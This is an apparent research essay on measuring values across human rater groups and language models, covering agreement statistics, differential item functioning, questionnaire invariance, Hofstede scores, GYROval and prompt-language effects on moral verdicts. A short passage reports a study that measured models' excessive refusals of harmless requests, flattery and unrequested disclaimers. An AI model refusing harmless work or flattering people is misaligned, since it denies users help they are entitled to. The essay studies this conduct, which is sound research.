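Suppose two groups perceive the same strength of tradition in every text, and this strength is normally distributed across texts. Group A applies the label "tradition" to texts more than 0.5 standard deviations above the average, which is 31% of them. Group B applies it to texts more than 1 standard deviation above the average, which is 16%. The groups disagree only about the 15% of texts in between, so they agree on 85%.

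Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Two groups that applied the label at random at these rates would agree on 0.31 × 0.16 + 0.69 × 0.84 = 63% of texts, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.63), or about 0.59. Chetvergov and colleagues report a similar kappa, 0.58, between pairs of human raters on their Russian texts. Many projects would accept a kappa of 0.59, even though group A applies the tradition label about twice as often as group B.

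The thresholds also distort trends. If every text in a newspaper archive became half a standard deviation more traditional, A's share would rise from 31% to 50% and B's from 16% to 31%. Although both groups saw the same change, A's share would rise by more percentage points (19 against 15) and B's by a larger factor (1.9 against 1.6).

Now suppose the label is "authority", and 16% of texts are about bosses, officials or courts, while another 15% are about respect for parents. Group A counts both kinds as authority, but group B leaves out the texts about parents. Again A applies the label to 31% of texts and B to 16%, with 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Asking B to apply the label more readily would solve the problem with tradition, but with authority, B would start labeling weaker cases about bosses and still leave out those about parents.

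High agreement wouldn't show that the labels are right either. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and warns that annotators may agree because they all misread a concept in the same way.

In both examples, the disagreements all went in one direction, with A applying the label to every disputed text. If each group instead applies the label to many texts that the other rejects, the groups can't differ only in their thresholds, unless the disagreements in one direction are chance errors. The hate speech labels that Bui and colleagues collected allow a rough check for this. Indian raters called 60% of the memes hateful, American raters called 51% hateful, and their labels matched on 67%. So about 21% of the memes were called hateful only by the Indian raters and 12% only by the Americans.

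Some of this disagreement is chance, since random mixed groups disagreed on 21% of memes. If we assume normally distributed perceptions and enough random error to produce that 21%, a threshold difference large enough to explain the gap between 51% and 60% would raise disagreement only to about 22%. The actual figure was 33%, so most of the extra disagreement probably comes from the cues or the translation. Labels also differed between countries far more on some topics than on others. American and Chinese labels matched on 61% of the political memes but only 42% of the memes about transgender people, though there were probably only about 20 memes on that topic.

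Raters' explanations can reveal a difference in concepts too. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) had people rate language models' answers for Arabic cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. Each of the 50 most disputed cases received both a 1 and a 5, almost always with a coherent reason for each. Most often the raters disagreed about whether an appropriate answer should take an explicit Arab-Islamic stance or treat different views even-handedly, and adjusting thresholds would not resolve that disagreement.

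When raters must choose one of several labels, researchers can check which labels they wrongly use in place of others. Chetvergov and colleagues did this in 2026 for 20 models, including Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.6-27B and Ministral-3-14B. The models labeled 13.7% of the tradition texts "conformity", but only 2.3% of the conformity texts "tradition". The models may just overuse "conformity", so the researchers reshuffled each model's errors at random, keeping fixed how often it wrongly used each label. The real data contained 4.5 times as many tradition texts labeled "conformity" as the reshuffled data. The same check would work for two countries' raters, with one country's labels as the reference.

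### Logistic regression

The standard test for differential item functioning (DIF) asks whether two groups label texts of the same strength differently. Let $p$ be the probability that a rater applies the label, $S$ the text's estimated strength, and $G$ the rater's group (0 for A, 1 for B). The full model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 S + b_2 G + b_3\,(S \times G).$$

Researchers first fit the model with strength alone, then add the group, then the interaction between the two. If adding the group improves the fit but adding the interaction doesn't, the groups have different thresholds, which is uniform DIF. If adding the interaction improves the fit, one group's labels change more with strength than the other's, which is non-uniform DIF.

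A group's threshold is the strength at which it applies the label half the time. With $b_0 = -1.5$, $b_1 = 3$, $b_2 = -1.5$ and $b_3 = 0$, the thresholds are 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, as in the tradition example. For a text at 0.75, halfway between the thresholds, 68% of A's raters and 32% of B's apply the label.

For "authority", the model also needs a variable for whether the text is about parents, and the interaction of that variable with the group. Without these terms, the regression would show a higher threshold in B but not the reason for it.

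Han and Paruzel-Czachura, in *Rethinking Measuring Moral Foundations in Prisoners*, tested the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire for differential item functioning (DIF) between 382 Polish prisoners and 382 other Poles. At least one item for each of the five foundations showed DIF, although everyone answered in Polish. They measured DIF by how much allowing for it improved the model's predictions, but they set the cut-off using 1,000 simulations without DIF, at a value that chance would exceed only 1% of the time. An item above the cut-off therefore probably has some DIF, but not necessarily much.

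### Models with a threshold for each rater

The regression treats a text's strength as known, whereas item response models estimate it together with the raters' thresholds. The simplest of these, the Rasch model, comes from exams and subtracts a question's difficulty from a student's ability. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) applies it to yes/no labels. There are no correct answers in this case, so a rater's "ability" is their tendency to call texts hateful.

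*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) uses a version for ten survey questions about each comment, with several answer options:

$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = h_c - d_q - v_r - u_k.$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $r$ chooses option $k$ over the one below it. It rises with the comment's hatefulness $h_c$ and falls with the question's difficulty $d_q$, the rater's severity $v_r$ and the step's difficulty $u_k$. A question about genocidal content is more difficult than one about insults because fewer comments are genocidal, and a more severe rater needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful. To compare groups, researchers compare their severities or add a term for each combination of rater group and type of text.

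It's unclear whether anyone has tested value labels in this way. The most developed examples concern hate speech. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) compared Black and white raters of English social media comments. For a typical Black rater, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring options were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when an equally hateful one targeted white people. For a typical white rater, the figure was 0.97. Agreement within each group was similar, so the usual statistics would not have shown this difference.

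In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) treated nine language models as raters: four closed models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and five with open weights (Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS 120B, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5). They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity. All nine models were less severe than the median human, which means they called comments hateful more readily.

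That average combines questions that the models treated differently. They applied the overall label "hate speech" even more readily than their severity predicted, but were generally stricter on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest, based on the cases with the largest disagreements, that the models take the severe questions more literally than people do.

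The models also agreed well about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, but some steps up the five-option scale took less hatefulness than the step below. Although the models tended to pick the same options, they evidently didn't use them as an evenly rising scale.

When raters answer several questions, researchers can also use ordinary factor analysis. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) did this for hate speech raters younger and older than 33 and concluded that the two groups lacked measurement invariance. But requiring equal loadings (p = 0.36) or equal intercepts (p = 0.82) did not significantly worsen the fit. Only requiring equal error variances did, and those aren't needed to compare the groups' averages. The younger group had only 143 raters, however, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference.

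### Anchor texts

All these methods need an estimate of each text's strength that means the same in both groups. If researchers estimated strength from each group's own labels, B's strictness would make the texts look weaker, and the difference in thresholds would disappear. They therefore need anchor texts that they already know both groups read alike. Anchoring vignettes serve the same purpose for ratings of moral dilemmas.

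Different choices of anchors can lead to different conclusions that fit the labels equally well. Suppose B's log-odds of applying "authority" are the same as A's for texts about bosses and courts, but 2 lower for texts about parents. If the texts about bosses and courts are the anchors, B has the same threshold as A in general, but under-applies the label to texts about parents. If the texts about parents are the anchors, B has a higher threshold in general, but applies the label to texts about bosses and courts more readily than that threshold predicts.

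Experts can pick anchors by judgment, but they will be tempted to pick obvious cases, which don't help locate a threshold. In the tradition example, both groups label every text above 1.0, so a hundred such texts would reveal no difference between the groups.

The usual statistical procedure starts with all texts as anchors, tests each for DIF, removes those that show it and repeats until the list stops changing. This is partly circular, because researchers need sound anchors to identify sound texts. It works if most texts are unbiased or their biases roughly cancel. If three-quarters of the collection were about parents, the procedure could discard the texts about bosses. Statisticians have also developed methods that don't require choosing anchors in advance, as in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021). These methods must still assume something to fix the scale,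 typically that most texts have no DIF.

Sachdeva and Boudol avoided the circularity by making human ratings the standard. They compared severities using 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each. This method can show that a model differs from people, but not that the people used the concept correctly.

Researchers could also ask both groups which of two texts expresses tradition more strongly. Raters' thresholds for applying the label don't affect the answer, so the groups in the tradition example would rank all the texts in the same order. Researchers could then see where in that order each group starts to apply the label. With "authority", the groups would rank the texts on parents differently, which would reveal the difference in concepts before anyone compared thresholds.

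### A crossed design with bilingual raters

When the groups speak different languages, they can only rate the same texts in translation, so a difference in labels can come from the translation or from the raters. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset of moral labels on hate speech, had only one annotator each for Persian, Italian and English, so a difference between those languages could also come from one person's habits.

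Researchers can hold language constant by comparing countries that share one. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared raters from several English-speaking countries on the same English posts. Agreement was about 79% between countries and 81% between random groups. This small gap equals 2.62 standard deviations because one standard deviation was only 0.8 percentage points.

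To compare Greek and English readers, researchers would have to vary the raters and the language separately. They could take 400 texts, half originally Greek and half originally English, and translate each into the other language. Greek monolinguals would read the Greek versions and English monolinguals the English ones. Bilinguals would read half of the texts in each language, assigned at random, so that nobody judges the same text twice. The results might look like this:

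| Comparison | What differs | Share labeled "tradition" |
|---|---|---|
| Greek monolinguals and bilinguals, both reading Greek | Raters | 31% and 28% |
| Bilinguals reading Greek and bilinguals reading English | Language of the text | 28% and 20% |
| Bilinguals and English monolinguals, both reading English | Raters | 20% and 16% |

The gap between the monolingual groups is 15 points. The language of the text accounts for 8 of them, and the raters account for the other 7 (3 + 4). A study with only monolinguals would have found the 15-point gap and might have attributed all of it to culture.

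The split assumes that the language affects monolinguals as much as bilinguals. Bilinguals may also judge differently when they read a foreign language, however good the translation is. As in the experiment with Switch and Footbridge, including native speakers of both languages would help separate this effect from the effect of the wording. The averages can also hide translation errors that cancel out. If the English wording leads raters to add the label to 20 texts and remove it from 20 others, the share of texts with the label will be the same in both versions. Researchers should therefore also compare the versions text by text.

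### How many raters and texts?

More texts can't make up for too few raters if the aim is to compare populations. Suppose raters' thresholds vary within each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $n$ raters per group, the standard error of the difference between the groups' average thresholds is at least $0.5\sqrt{2/n}$, however many texts they read. Detecting the gap of 0.5 in the tradition example with 80% probability takes about 16 raters per group. Detecting a gap of 0.2 takes about 100.

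ValueEval'24 had only about seven annotators per language. Comparing its Greek and English teams could show that those teams label differently, which would be useful to anyone working with the dataset. The result would be much weaker evidence about Greek and English readers in general.

The number of texts matters more for finding out which cues cause a difference. If 5% of texts mention parents, a random sample of 400 contains only about 20 of them. Researchers would do better to select texts so that every suspected cue is common. With several raters per text, they can also use more information than the majority vote. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) estimates the probability that a text counts as unsafe in each cultural region. It calls a text culturally sensitive if this probability is above a cut-off in only one region, and tests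 how the share of such texts changes with the cut-off.

Differences in cue weights are hard to estimate even with a large dataset. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for them in D3CODE, which after cleaning had about 4,300 raters from 21 countries and 32 ratings per sentence. They split the raters at random into two similar halves, with an average of about 100 raters per country in each, and analyzed the halves separately. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. For example, Egyptian raters responded differently to abusive words than other raters in one half, but this effect didn't pass the statistical test in the other. The test was strict and the model included a great many possible effects, so a real effect could easily have failed it in one half. A study that tested a few cues chosen in advance would need fewer raters, but repeating it with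 new raters would still be wise.

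## Do human value questionnaires measure the same thing in language models?

Factor analysis relies on differences between respondents. For example, three items appear to measure one value when people who agree with one tend to agree with the other two. A single language model is one respondent, so researchers who want to test invariance between people and models first have to decide what to use in place of a sample of people.

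### Many models, personas or repeated samples

There are three usual choices:

- **Many models.** Each model counts as one respondent, and the loadings describe how models differ from each other.
- **Personas.** One model answers as many different people. The loadings then describe which answers the model treats as going together in people.
- **Repeated samples.** One model answers the questionnaire many times, with some randomness in each answer. The loadings describe how these chance variations go together.

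The same model can give opposite results depending on how researchers generate the responses. If the model agrees with every tradition item when it plays a devout villager and rejects them all when it plays a secular student, the items will form a nearly perfect factor across personas. If researchers drop the personas and ask each question 100 times, always in a new conversation, the answers are independent, so the items won't correlate, however strongly the model favors tradition.

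In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times, keeping its earlier answers in the conversation. An item about being inventive, meant to measure open-mindedness, had a loading of 0.60 on that trait in a sample of 470 people but only 0.25 in GPT-4. Open-mindedness therefore explained 36% of the variance in people's answers to this item and 6% in the model's. They had to leave out another 18 items because GPT-4's answer to each never varied.

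This is weaker evidence against metric invariance than it looks, because standardized loadings like these depend on how much the trait varies in the group as well as on how the question works. If the variance of open-mindedness across the 100 runs were only 12% of its variance among people, the loading would fall from 0.60 to 0.25 even if the question worked identically. We would expect little variation because every run used the same model. But Sühr and colleagues also report failures of invariance when personas supplied the variation, and this objection doesn't apply to those.

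Using many models avoids the problem, but the models may not be independent. Sühr and colleagues point out that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few pretrained ones. Counting these as 4,500 independent respondents would overstate how large and varied the sample is.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) had 56 models complete 29 scales and tasks on personality and attitudes to risk, which people had already completed in earlier studies. Ten of the models were proprietary, including GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude Opus. The other 46 had open weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters.

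The personality questionnaire contains statements worded in both directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues write respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ the trait and $b$ a habit of choosing high or low answers whatever the question. The sign $k$ is +1 for forward-worded items and −1 for reverse-worded ones. A respondent's average answer is therefore $\theta + b$ on the forward items and $2m - \theta + b$ on the reverse items. Across respondents, the covariance of these two averages is

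$$\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2.$$

It is negative if respondents differ mostly in the trait, and positive if they differ mostly in their answering habits.

For the five personality traits, the correlations between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the language models. In this statistical model, answering habits accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between language models. Five of the language models gave the same answer to every question, but the correlations stayed positive without them. Some language models tended to give low answers, so the habit wasn't always one of agreeing.

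These percentages describe differences between models. If developers train all their models to be calm and agreeable, those traits will hardly vary, and even a modest habit will account for most of the remaining variation. So the result is strong evidence that the questionnaire can't rank models on personality, but it doesn't show that 81–90% of any one model's answer is habit. The proprietary models had about as much bias as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

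A high Cronbach's alpha offers no protection, because alpha only measures whether answers go together. Take a scale of ten forward-worded items, and suppose that models don't differ on the trait at all but that habit and random error each contribute half of the variance. Any two answers will correlate at 0.5, and alpha will be

$$\frac{10 \times 0.5}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} = 0.91,$$

which most researchers would call excellent. If five of the items are worded in reverse and scored accordingly, the habit cancels out of the total and alpha falls to −1.1. Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in real data. For models, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-worded items, and it was negative on balanced ones, reaching −0.52 on one task.

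That work didn't test value questionnaires, but a tendency to give high answers could easily affect them too. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes only people who hold a value, never people who reject it, so a model with this tendency will seem to hold all the values strongly and consistently. Schwartz's correction, which subtracts each respondent's average answer, works well if the tendency is equally strong for every item. A model that always gave the same answer would then score zero on each value. Without the correction, a model's PVQ scores can still reflect the tendency.

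### Models that answer as particular people

Some researchers replace survey respondents with language models that are given personas. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested this with 37 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and developers of open-weight models. In their data, 263 Lithuanian employees had answered 68 survey items about their work and their attitudes to change. The models received descriptions of real respondents and answered the same items.

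Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined six comparisons, including correlations, reliability and factor structure, into a similarity score. The best model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the 100 people it was imitating scored 0.89. A simple statistical program that drew random answers using only the distributions and correlations in other people's data scored 0.82. By this measure, the language model did no better than a program that a researcher with a small human sample could already build.

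The models got the direction of many relationships right, but their answers varied less than people's. The standard deviation of answers within one questionnaire was 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for people. The researchers also tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third. None appeared in the human data, but four appeared in the models' answers. A researcher who used such answers to study whether religiosity affects tolerance through tradition might well find an effect that doesn't exist in people.

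Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested invariance more directly. A digital twin is a model that is given a person's earlier survey answers and used to predict the rest. The study used Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus to answer Big Five items. In the first of two datasets, Gemma's answers grouped into the five expected traits regardless of how much information it had about the person, while the other models' answers often did so only partly. No comparison between people and twins reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger in the twins.

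The stronger loadings are consistent with the tidy Lithuanian results. If a prompt describes someone as sociable, the model may make all of that person's answers sociable, whereas real people answer less consistently. But some of the disagreement comes from the human data, since people's answers in the second dataset didn't divide cleanly into the Big Five either.

Neither of these tests concerned values, but Zhang and Ma also compared human and model associations with words from moral foundations theory. The models were older and mostly small (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). Fewer than half of the words in the combined networks appeared in both the human and the model associations, though the human and model groupings overlapped more than chance would predict. The models had therefore learned only part of how people connect moral words.

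### The constant in Hofstede's scores

Comparing a model with published national scores raises a problem that would remain even if the model understood every question as people do. Many studies use Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which has four questions for each of six cultural dimensions. *Power distance*, for example, is how far people accept that power is distributed unequally. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) gives its formula as

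$$\text{PDI} = 35(m_7 - m_2) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C,$$

where $m_k$ is the average answer to question $k$ and $C$ is a constant that the researcher chooses. The other five dimensions have similar formulas, each with its own constant.

Hofstede's published scores for power distance are 95 for Saudi Arabia and 40 for the United States. Suppose a model's answers give −10 before the constant is added. A constant of 50 would give the model the same score as the United States, and a constant of 105 would give it the same score as Saudi Arabia. The model's distance from either country is therefore undefined until the constant is set.

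*CulFiT* (2025) nevertheless evaluates models by their distance from Hofstede's scores on all six dimensions. By choosing the six constants, a researcher could make that distance zero for any model and any one country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) rescales the models' scores to run from 0 to 100, like the published ones, but this doesn't establish which model score corresponds to an American score of 40.

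A researcher could set the constant $C$ by giving the questions to a comparable sample of Americans and choosing the value that gives them a score of 40. Using the same constant for the model would make the distance well defined, but the distance would be meaningful only if scalar invariance held between Americans and the model.

*Calibrated to Whom?* avoids the constant by using only differences between two profiles. If a model answers once as a Saudi and once as an American, subtracting one score from the other cancels $C$. Researchers can compare the result with the difference between the two countries, but they must still choose which human data to trust. Saudi Arabia scores 55 points above the United States on power distance in Hofstede's data, but only 32 above if the Saudi score comes from a 2021 study by Almutairi and colleagues. For indulgence, the differences are −16 and −54.

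Comparing answers question by question also avoids the constant, but answering habits can still affect the results. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, first released in November 2025, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté gave ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey. All ten leaned toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, and they gave fairly neutral answers on most topics. Part of this resemblance could come from cautious answering, because a model that stays near the middle of the scale will be closest to countries whose averages are also near the middle. But the models took progressive positions on some issues, such as social tolerance, which caution alone wouldn't produce.

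### Schwartz's circle and GYROval

There is also evidence that models' answers have a meaningful structure. According to the literature review in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), Rozen and colleagues recovered Schwartz's circle of values from models' answers under certain prompts. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported construct validity for some models' simulated personalities, partly by checking whether scores on two Big Five questionnaires agreed.

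Random or constant answers would not produce a circle in which tradition lies next to conformity and opposite self-direction. But a model could produce it from learned patterns in how people's values correlate, without having values of its own. The questionnaire may also have been in the model's training data, since Didenko and colleagues say that researchers have documented the PVQ in training data. Because the circle appears only under some prompts, it may better describe the people a prompt leads the model to imitate than the model itself. The circle would still be useful for simulating survey respondents if the loadings and averages are also accurate.

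GYROval is a new benchmark with 224 short scenarios, each offering two defensible choices. Half contrast obedience with emancipative values, and half contrast sacred with secular ones. A model's score is the share of its answers that favor the emancipative or the secular side. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and several Russian models, and also gave 11 of them the scenarios in Russian.

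They varied the model's role (adviser, agent, someone choosing on another's behalf, or judge of another's behavior), the theme, the language and the randomness of the answers. For the first three, they found the following:

| What varied | Rank correlation, obedient–emancipative | Rank correlation, sacred–secular | Change in scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.65 | 0.35 | Up to 0.22 |
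| Theme | 0.59 | 0.41 | Up to 0.21 |
| English or Russian | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.03 and 0.04 on average |

All these rank correlations were higher than chance would predict, and randomness hardly affected the ranks. For role and theme, the correlation would have been below 1 even if the ranking were perfectly stable, because each role and theme had its own scenarios. The correlation of 0.35 for role was 62% of the highest value that Didenko and colleagues thought achievable.

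The changes of more than 20% of the scale came from role and theme, while translation into Russian moved scores very little. Models chose the emancipative or secular option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behavior, but 57% of the time when acting for a user. Some of that gap may come from the scenarios written for each role. Even so, a benchmark with more scenarios about judging others would make every model look more emancipative.

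Rankings were most stable at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both axes, whereas gpt-oss-120b moved from 4th to 18th on the sacred–secular axis. The results therefore support the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the emancipative option more readily than GPT-5, but they support few claims about the order of models in the middle.

### What stable ranks show without people

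Didenko and colleagues gave none of the scenarios to people. Without a human baseline, we can't say whether 67% is a high or low rate of choosing the emancipative option. It might be ordinary in Sweden and unusual in Russia, or the scenarios might make that option so attractive that nearly everyone would pick it. Comparing a model's score with countries' scores would require scalar invariance between models and people, which the benchmark can't test without human responses.

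Stable ranks don't show that the tendency is a value. In the 141 scenarios where an automated check could identify the emancipative or secular option, that option came second 91.5% of the time, and the order of the options was fixed. If the same imbalance held throughout the benchmark, two models that ignored the scenarios and chose the second option 70% and 50% of the time would score about 0.67 and 0.50. They would also keep the same rank order in nearly every role, theme and language. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial order effect in a pilot study, but no record remains of how many models or scenarios it covered. They plan to rerun part of the benchmark with the options in both orders, which should settle whether option order explains the stable ranks.

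Comparing answers with behavior is a harder test. Didenko and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, STONIC, in which models' PVQ answers were almost unrelated to the values they expressed when writing freely about situations (median rank correlation 0.04 across 14 models). *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and the purity foundation correlated with each other as theory predicts, but correlated weakly or negatively with the models' behavior in related tasks. Scores that correlate with each other as expected may therefore still not describe anything outside the questionnaire.

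The answer format may partly explain why questionnaire scores can fail to match a model's behavior. *AuAu* (2026) tests models for authoritarian leanings. Scores from fixed answer options had a median correlation of 0.01 with behavior in realistic settings, compared with 0.65 for open-ended answers to psychometric questions. Both estimates are very imprecise, with 95% intervals from −0.47 to 0.61 for fixed options and from 0.02 to 0.91 for open-ended answers, so the advantage of open-ended answers still needs confirmation.

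### Questionnaires made for models

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop adapting human tests and develop new ones based on how models actually differ. Anxiety may mean nothing in a model, while a tendency to refuse harmless requests has no close human counterpart. Unlike psychologists, researchers who test models can also change a model's training or the order of the answers and check whether the score changes as they predicted. But they would have to decide what population of models a test is for, and that population changes with every release.

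Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire for language models. It began with 300 items about behavior such as excessive refusals, flattery and unrequested disclaimers. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered each item 30 times. The answers yielded five factors, including verbosity and guardedness, with alphas of at least 0.93.

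Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same five traits. The models' self-descriptions correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09 on average, with the highest correlation, 0.40, for verbosity. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them can't explain the low average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

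Replacing human traits with traits of models didn't solve the problem in this case, which suggests that the problem comes partly from asking models to describe themselves. Tests made for models could still work if they scored behavior instead, and they would be a sensible way to compare models. We can't use them to find out whether a model cares more about tradition than Greeks do, because that comparison needs questions that make sense for both.

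GYROval's format may be a better starting point for comparisons with people, since respondents choose what to do in a scenario instead of describing themselves. Researchers could give the scenarios to people in several countries, with the options in random order, and test invariance between the countries before adding the models. They could also ask both people and models to explain their choices in their own words. If people and models chose the same option for unrelated reasons, equal scores would be poor evidence of shared values.

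## Why a model's moral judgments change with the prompt language

Translating GYROval into Russian hardly changed models' scores, but other studies have found that the same model judges differently in different languages. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs...* (Agarwal et al., 2024) found such differences in GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2, with GPT-4 the most consistent. In MultiTP (2025), Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave trolley dilemmas to 19 models in more than 100 languages and found that agreement with human preferences varied by language. These models are now old, and neither result explains why the answers changed with the language.

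### Five explanations

| Explanation | Why the answer would change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed norms | Text in a language teaches the model its speakers' values | Answers in the language don't move toward its speakers' answers |
| Changed question | The translation makes the act sound better or worse | The shift survives independent translations, or occurs when the question stays in one language |
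| Weaker command | The model misreads the question or reasons less well | Models that are fluent in both languages shift just as much |
| Reasoning language | Thinking a case through in another language leads to other arguments | Changing only the language of the reasoning has no effect |
| Uneven safety training | Developers teach cautious answers mainly in English | The shift is as large before safety training as after it |

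Several of these explanations can be true at once. The reasoning-language explanation is incomplete on its own, because it identifies where the change arises but not why reasoning in Chinese, for instance, would lead to a milder verdict. The reason might be norms the model absorbed or its weaker command of the language.

### Separating the story from the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which let Li and colleagues vary the language of a story and the language of the reasoning separately. Nine models from 2025 had to condemn or excuse the narrator of each story in the Reddit and Chinese collections. Each model judged every story four times, once for each combination of story language and reasoning language (English or Chinese). The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Ernie 4.5, GLM-4.6, Grok 4, Magistral Medium, Nemotron Nano 9B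 and gpt-oss-20b.

Let $Y(s,t)$ be the percentage of stories a model condemns when the story is in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $t$. The input effect is the average change from switching the story's language:

$$\Delta_{\text{input}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(\text{CN},\text{EN}) - Y(\text{EN},\text{EN})| + |Y(\text{CN},\text{CN}) - Y(\text{EN},\text{CN})|\big).$$

The reasoning effect is the average change from switching the language of the reasoning:

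$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(\text{EN},\text{CN}) - Y(\text{EN},\text{EN})| + |Y(\text{CN},\text{CN}) - Y(\text{CN},\text{EN})|\big).$$

Suppose a model condemns these percentages of stories:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 40% | 32% |
| Story in Chinese | 37% | 30% |

An ordinary comparison between an all-English and an all-Chinese prompt would show a drop of 10 points. The formulas give an input effect of (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 points and a reasoning effect of (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5 points.

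Averaged over the nine real models, the reasoning effect was 7.2 points and the input effect 3.5 points on the Reddit stories, compared with 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese stories. The effects varied widely between models. Ernie's reasoning effect was above 20 points, while both of Claude's effects were below 3.

Li and colleagues describe this in their abstract as twice the variance, but the figures are average shifts in the share of stories condemned. When changed verdicts are counted instead, changing the story's language flipped about as many verdicts on the Reddit stories as changing the language of the reasoning. On the Chinese stories, it flipped up to 1.8 times as many, depending on the model.

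The two results are compatible because flips can cancel. If a change turns 10 verdicts in 100 from "excuse" to "condemn" and another 10 the other way, the share condemned stays the same. Reasoning in Chinese mostly made verdicts milder, while translating a story evidently moved them in both directions. Translation could well have this effect by changing the question, since some translated sentences will make a narrator look worse and others better. Many of the stories were probably also close calls, since in about half of the Reddit stories whose verdict differed between the all-English and all-Chinese prompts, changing either the story's language or the reasoning language alone was enough to flip it.

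The formulas also count some noise as an effect because they use absolute values, which can't be negative. If a fifth of the 847 Reddit verdicts flipped in random directions, the share condemned would typically move by about 1.2 points. That is a third of the measured input effect but only a sixth of the reasoning effect.

A mistranslation can't directly explain the reasoning effect, because the story stays the same while the language of the reasoning changes. With Google Translate, the reasoning effect was still 2.3 times the input effect.

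Li and colleagues predicted the verdicts from the stories' moral concerns. The concerns ranked similarly by weight in all four language conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but the intercept changed with the language of the reasoning. This resembles a failure of scalar invariance, where raters use similar criteria but different thresholds. However, a high rank correlation is weak evidence that the weights are equal in size, and Ernie's weights varied considerably.

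Li and colleagues write that models apply "the same priorities more leniently" in Chinese, but they also conclude that reasoning in Chinese activates different moral frameworks. The regressions support the claim about leniency. They base the claim about frameworks on their reading of individual answers, which can show that such cases exist but not that they are typical.

### A language instruction that is also a persona

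The main weakness of the design is how Li and colleagues set the reasoning language. One of their instructions was "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which gives the model a persona as well as a language. When they told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the shift became smaller but did not disappear, so the persona may explain part of the effect.

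Models did not always reason in the language they were instructed to use. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini never reasoned in Chinese, so Li and colleagues excluded them. The remaining models nearly always reasoned in Chinese when instructed to, but compliance with the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story ranged from 0% to 97% and was lowest for Chinese-made models. A model that reasons in Chinese under both instructions provides little evidence about the effect of switching. When the comparison is limited to models that complied well, the effect of reasoning language on the Chinese stories falls from 2.1 to 1.6 times the effect of input language.

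The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning was associated with milder verdicts. Models may have been more lenient in Chinese partly because they reasoned less. Comparing equally thorough answers in the two languages would help check this.

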